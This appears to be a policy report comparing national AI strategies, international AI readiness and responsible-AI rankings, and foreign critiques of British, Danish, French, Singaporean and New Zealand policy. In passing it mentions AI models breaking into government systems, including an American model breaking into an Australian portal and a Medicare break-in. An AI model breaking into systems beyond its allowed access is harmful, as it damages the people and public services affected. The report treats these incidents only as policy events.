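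The Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses how well each of 195 governments can harness AI to benefit the public (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). It uses 69 indicators in six areas: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public-sector adoption, the AI industry and its spread through the economy, and resilience. Governance and resilience include protection from harm, while the other four areas mostly cover a country's ability to plan for, build and use AI.

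The Global AI Index focuses more on industrial strength. Its three parts are implementation, innovation and investment, which include the supply of skilled people and private investment in AI companies, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*.

The table compares ranks on these indices. The organisers' published scores give only a range for some countries on the responsible AI index.

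| Country | Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | Readiness or investment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21st at best | 1st on both |
| China | In the forties | 8th on readiness; 2nd on the Global AI Index |
| Singapore | In the forties | 3rd on the Global AI Index |
| United Kingdom | 7th | 2nd on readiness; 4th on the Global AI Index |
| Canada | 19th at best | 12th on readiness |
| France | 4th | 3rd on readiness |
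| Netherlands | 5th | 4th on readiness |
| Germany | 6th | 5th on readiness |
| Nigeria | 38th | 70th on readiness |
| New Zealand | About 39th | 40th on readiness, in the 2024 edition |

The United States leads both rankings that reward capacity. Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, reports a US readiness score of 87.20, almost ten points ahead of Britain's. The US scored 53.34 on the responsible AI index, behind at least 20 countries, including Colombia. Singapore and China drop even further. Nigeria ranks 32 places higher on responsibility than on readiness.

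France, the Netherlands and Germany each rank about the same on both indices, with a difference of at most one place. This is modest evidence that a government can prepare for AI and protect people from it at the same time. But all three are rich EU members with strong institutions, so their results may owe as much to wealth and European law as to their national AI strategies.

A high score in one part of an index can also mislead. Australia and Britain both scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity on the readiness index, as did Egypt and Serbia, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. That part measures whether a government has a clear vision, commits resources to it and cooperates internationally, all of which a government can do without requiring anyone to test a model.

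China's results show how hard it is to rank a country from outside. China rose from 23rd to 8th on the readiness index in a year. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of the country's abilities, and think it still ranks too low because outsiders can see little of what its government does. But they also changed the index's central question that year, so the two editions are hard to compare.

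Organisers also have to choose how much each indicator counts. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) includes this among the features it compares across rankings. The choice can change the order of countries even when their scores stay the same. Suppose country A scores 90 for investment and 40 for protecting rights, while country B scores 50 and 70. If both subjects count equally, A leads by 65 to 60. If rights count twice as much as investment, B leads by about 63 to 57.

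These rankings cannot show whether a national strategy fits with a risk framework, because they do not measure whether officials could examine a frontier model before its release, how soon they would hear about a break-in, or whether a promise to investors stops them from regulating. They also score each country mostly on what happens inside its borders, so the United States does not drop in rank when an American model breaks into an Australian portal.

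### The Dutch study of four strategies

Researchers who study a few countries closely can consider what a ranking leaves out, such as a government's motives. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), written for the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, compares the strategies of Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore. The Dutch foreign ministry commissioned the research while preparing its own strategy for AI diplomacy.

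The study rates each country on four things: research on AI safety and auditing; responsibility, data privacy and sovereignty; promoting investment; and seeking international consensus. The ratings are informed opinions based on government documents, other desk research and meetings with experts and national representatives, and another team could reasonably rate the countries differently.

Heijmans and colleagues describe Britain's attitude as laissez-faire, aligned with the United States and focused on foreign investors. They praise Britain's AI Security Institute as a strong research effort. But they think Britain has exposed itself to risks to data privacy and sovereignty, and fault it for withdrawing from efforts to reach international agreement.

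They also suggest that Britain put AI legislation on hold to appease American investors, particularly those close to President Trump. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about the policies. They cite a bill to create an AI Authority as a major stalled measure, but an individual member of the House of Lords introduced it, not the government. They also report that Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement because it feared overregulation. That was the American argument, not the reason Britain gave at the time. Still, the government did delay the law it had promised, and wanting to please Washington is a plausible reason.

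Denmark gets credit for bringing AI into public services in line with its own laws and values. A government taskforce wants AI to save at least 50 million working hours a year by 2035, roughly the work of 30,000 full-time employees. The government also put 62.5 million kroner, about €8.4 million, into Danish-language models, Danish text data and a research centre, partly because it worried about relying on large foreign companies. Heijmans and colleagues thought Denmark did too little internationally and offered private firms too little. Five months later Denmark signed the Call for Control, which suggests that a strategy with little international content is a poor predictor of what a government will sign.

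The authors consider France the most balanced of the four. It has set aside almost €2.5 billion for its AI strategy and spreads the money over many promising ideas, an approach they compare to that of DARPA, the American defence research agency. They credit this approach with producing competitive start-ups and research centres. France's weakness is that no central body governs AI. Even INESIA, its institute for testing AI, coordinates existing agencies and has no legal personality. In an emergency, a foreign government might not know which French office to warn.

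Singapore receives the most favourable assessment. Heijmans and colleagues admire its choice of a few industries, its work on safety and its search for consensus, and their main reservation is that it relies heavily on private initiatives. Yet Singapore ranks in the forties on the responsible AI index, because the two groups counted different things. The Dutch researchers gave credit for testing tools and scientific meetings, which Singapore has plenty of. The index's researchers looked for protections such as enforceable rules, independent oversight and ways for people to complain, and Singapore has few of these.

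The study covers countries chosen for their strong policies, as its authors acknowledge, so a criticism of Denmark does not mean that Denmark is behind most of the world. They also thought most of the policies were too new to evaluate properly. Part of the study's assessment of Britain is now out of date, because the British prime minister now wants a G20 agreement on AI safety.

### British views of Britain, the United States and Canada

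Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) calls Britain "noticeably absent" from the Call for Control. Chatham House is a London institute, so this is a British view of British policy, not a foreign one. The criticism is also mild. The paper describes the Call as only a call to action, though possibly a sign that middle powers (countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China) are learning to coordinate. It argues that Britain should help drive that coordination while taking a leading role on AI security.

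In March 2026 the same institute, Chatham House, published *Breaking the deadlock*, which argues that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that this makes coordination "close to impossible". It blames the economics and politics of AI, not a lack of foresight. The paper advises governments and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to use it to reach an agreement.

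Events since then partly support this. The break-ins began in June, and in September, 20 countries that had mostly been content with voluntary measures called for mandatory testing. But the crisis did not change the American position on global rules, so the obstacle that Chatham House identified remains.

Iida and colleagues, also writing from Britain, see a July 2025 US order on exporting complete packages of AI technology as part of a contest for supremacy, citing its stated aim of continued "technological dominance". They still rank the United States first, which suggests that foreign assessors can admire a country's capacity while worrying about how it intends to use it.

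Canada has drawn the opposite criticism, that it adopts too little AI. In February 2026, four months before Canada published its strategy, the British defence and security institute RUSI argued in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* that Canada and Britain had often failed to turn their advantages in AI into practical use. It blamed their limited scale and wanted them to pool expertise, resources and standards. The Canadian strategy's target of 60% of businesses using AI addresses that complaint, although there is no evidence that RUSI influenced it. Shared standards would also help with testing, so that part of RUSI's proposal serves both growth and safety.

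### How other governments have reacted

A government that criticises another's AI policy may object to the policy or to the government behind it. One test is whether the complaint would still apply if a friendlier country had adopted the same plan.

President Xi Jinping's criticism of the United States mostly fails that test. On 17 July 2026, weeks after Washington had cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, he told an audience in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also warned against stretching the idea of national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reads this as aimed at the United States. Xi was promoting China's rival AI organisation at the time, so he had an interest in making American policy look selfish. Countries that lost access to the models could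 still reasonably share his complaint.

European unease is also mainly about how Washington behaves. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports alarm in Europe that the Oval Office apparently had sole discretion over the limits on new models. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* argues that the United States had already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Neither complaint is about the growth measures in America's AI Action Plan, and a European government could copy most of those measures and still object to being cut off without warning.

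France acted on such doubts when it initially opposed EU membership of the American-led Pax Silica, but the EU joined in late June 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites the dispute as an example of Europe's fragmentation. It says that suspicion of the United States is growing rapidly, but that countries still align with Washington's framework because they have not built their own.

The EU's statement at the UN Dialogue in Geneva in July was closer to a criticism of policy. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU's representative, Roberto Viola, warned of a race to the bottom, while the American representative stressed adoption and economic growth. Viola's warning would apply to any country that loosened its rules to attract companies, whoever governed it.

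Governments have judged Britain less harshly. Canada and Norway, two of the Call's leading supporters, reached AI agreements with Britain within two months of its refusal to sign, so they evidently did not think the refusal made it a bad partner. They had a practical reason to work with Britain, which was to learn from its AI Security Institute. In April, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to do so after the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Her statement is weak evidence because she was praising her own institute, but the later agreements support it.

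The US government is the main source of resistance to Britain's proposed G20 pact. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a British government trying to balance the American administration's opposition to international regulation against increasingly dire warnings from AI companies. One unnamed senior figure wanted to assemble something close to a coalition of the willing. Such a group would be much like the signatories of the Call.

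### Developing countries' complaint at the UN

The more basic complaint of many developing countries is that they have to use technology and rules made elsewhere. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this problem at the Geneva dialogue. Most advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability are in the United States and China. Other countries must often choose between closed American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download, and they have little say over the standards for either.

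The UN's scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. The panel argued that the divide is in countries' ability to influence how AI develops, not only in their access to it.

This complaint applies to both opportunity-led strategies and risk frameworks. If an American company sells a complete package of chips and models to an African government, adoption rises but the buyer controls no more of the technology than before. If 20 mostly wealthy governments agree on how to test frontier models, their standards may not cover the languages or uses that matter elsewhere. The Call's signatories, which include Kenya and South Africa, want trusted evaluation in every region. This partly addresses the complaint, and would do so better if evaluators from those regions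 helped write the tests.

Between the two editions of the responsible AI index, the average number of its topics that national frameworks covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The percentage increase was larger in the South, but the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. In the South, 78% of the frameworks are not binding, compared with 42% in the North. Few countries in either group require developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems to local conditions.

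Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in a July discussion saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it too abstract. The meeting produced a proposal to link existing initiatives in a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House thinks this could help countries strengthen their collective position but could not counter American and Chinese dominance. China's new organisation may appeal to the same countries, but a government that switches from American to Chinese models is still using technology that others control.

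Some governments of developing countries misuse AI themselves, as well as being harmed by decisions made abroad. The index's researchers found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries, and they documented uses with unacceptable risks in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. A better strategy document would not necessarily change how governments behave.

### Whether foreign judgement has changed any plan

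New Zealand is the clearest case of foreign judgement affecting a national strategy. In MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), the technology minister asked Cabinet to approve the strategy and complained that the country had done badly in international rankings. It was 40th of 188 on the readiness index and 35th of 36 on a Stanford University index. The minister argued that these rankings made it harder to attract talent and investment. He also pointed out that many indices include whether a country has an AI strategy, and that New Zealand was the only OECD member without one.

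He said openly that a public position on AI was important "for the purposes of overseas rankings" and for attracting foreign capital. The rankings helped persuade the government to publish a strategy, but they did not make it more cautious. The paper proposed no new law and identified no immediate cost. An index that gives points for having a strategy can encourage a government to write one without doing much more.

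In a comment included in the same paper, New Zealand's privacy commissioner argued that the strategy covered AI's benefits well but missed the chance to consider its risks properly. He did not think the country needed an AI-specific law yet, but he wanted an updated Privacy Act and noted that four in five New Zealanders considered existing AI regulation inadequate. The minister still asked colleagues to approve a light-touch approach.

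The minister also asked Cabinet to promise that New Zealand's rules would be "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". This limits how strictly New Zealand can regulate, but the limit depends on other countries' laws. If Australia passes its law on frontier developers, New Zealand could adopt similar duties without breaking the promise. Foreign laws may therefore give New Zealand more room to regulate than foreign criticism has.

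Elsewhere, pressure has changed particular decisions more than whole strategies. The White House let Britain's institute test new models again after British lobbying, but it continued to oppose global rules. Australia promised to impose duties on frontier developers only after the Medicare break-in, which explains the promise better than foreign criticism does.

Foreign pressure can also push a country towards lighter rules. If Clingendael and the European Council on Foreign Relations are right, American influence helped to delay Britain's AI law. What Britain has gained in return is uncertain. By July 2026, a technology deal with the United States that was supposed to bring £150 billion of investment was reportedly on hold, according to Chatham House.
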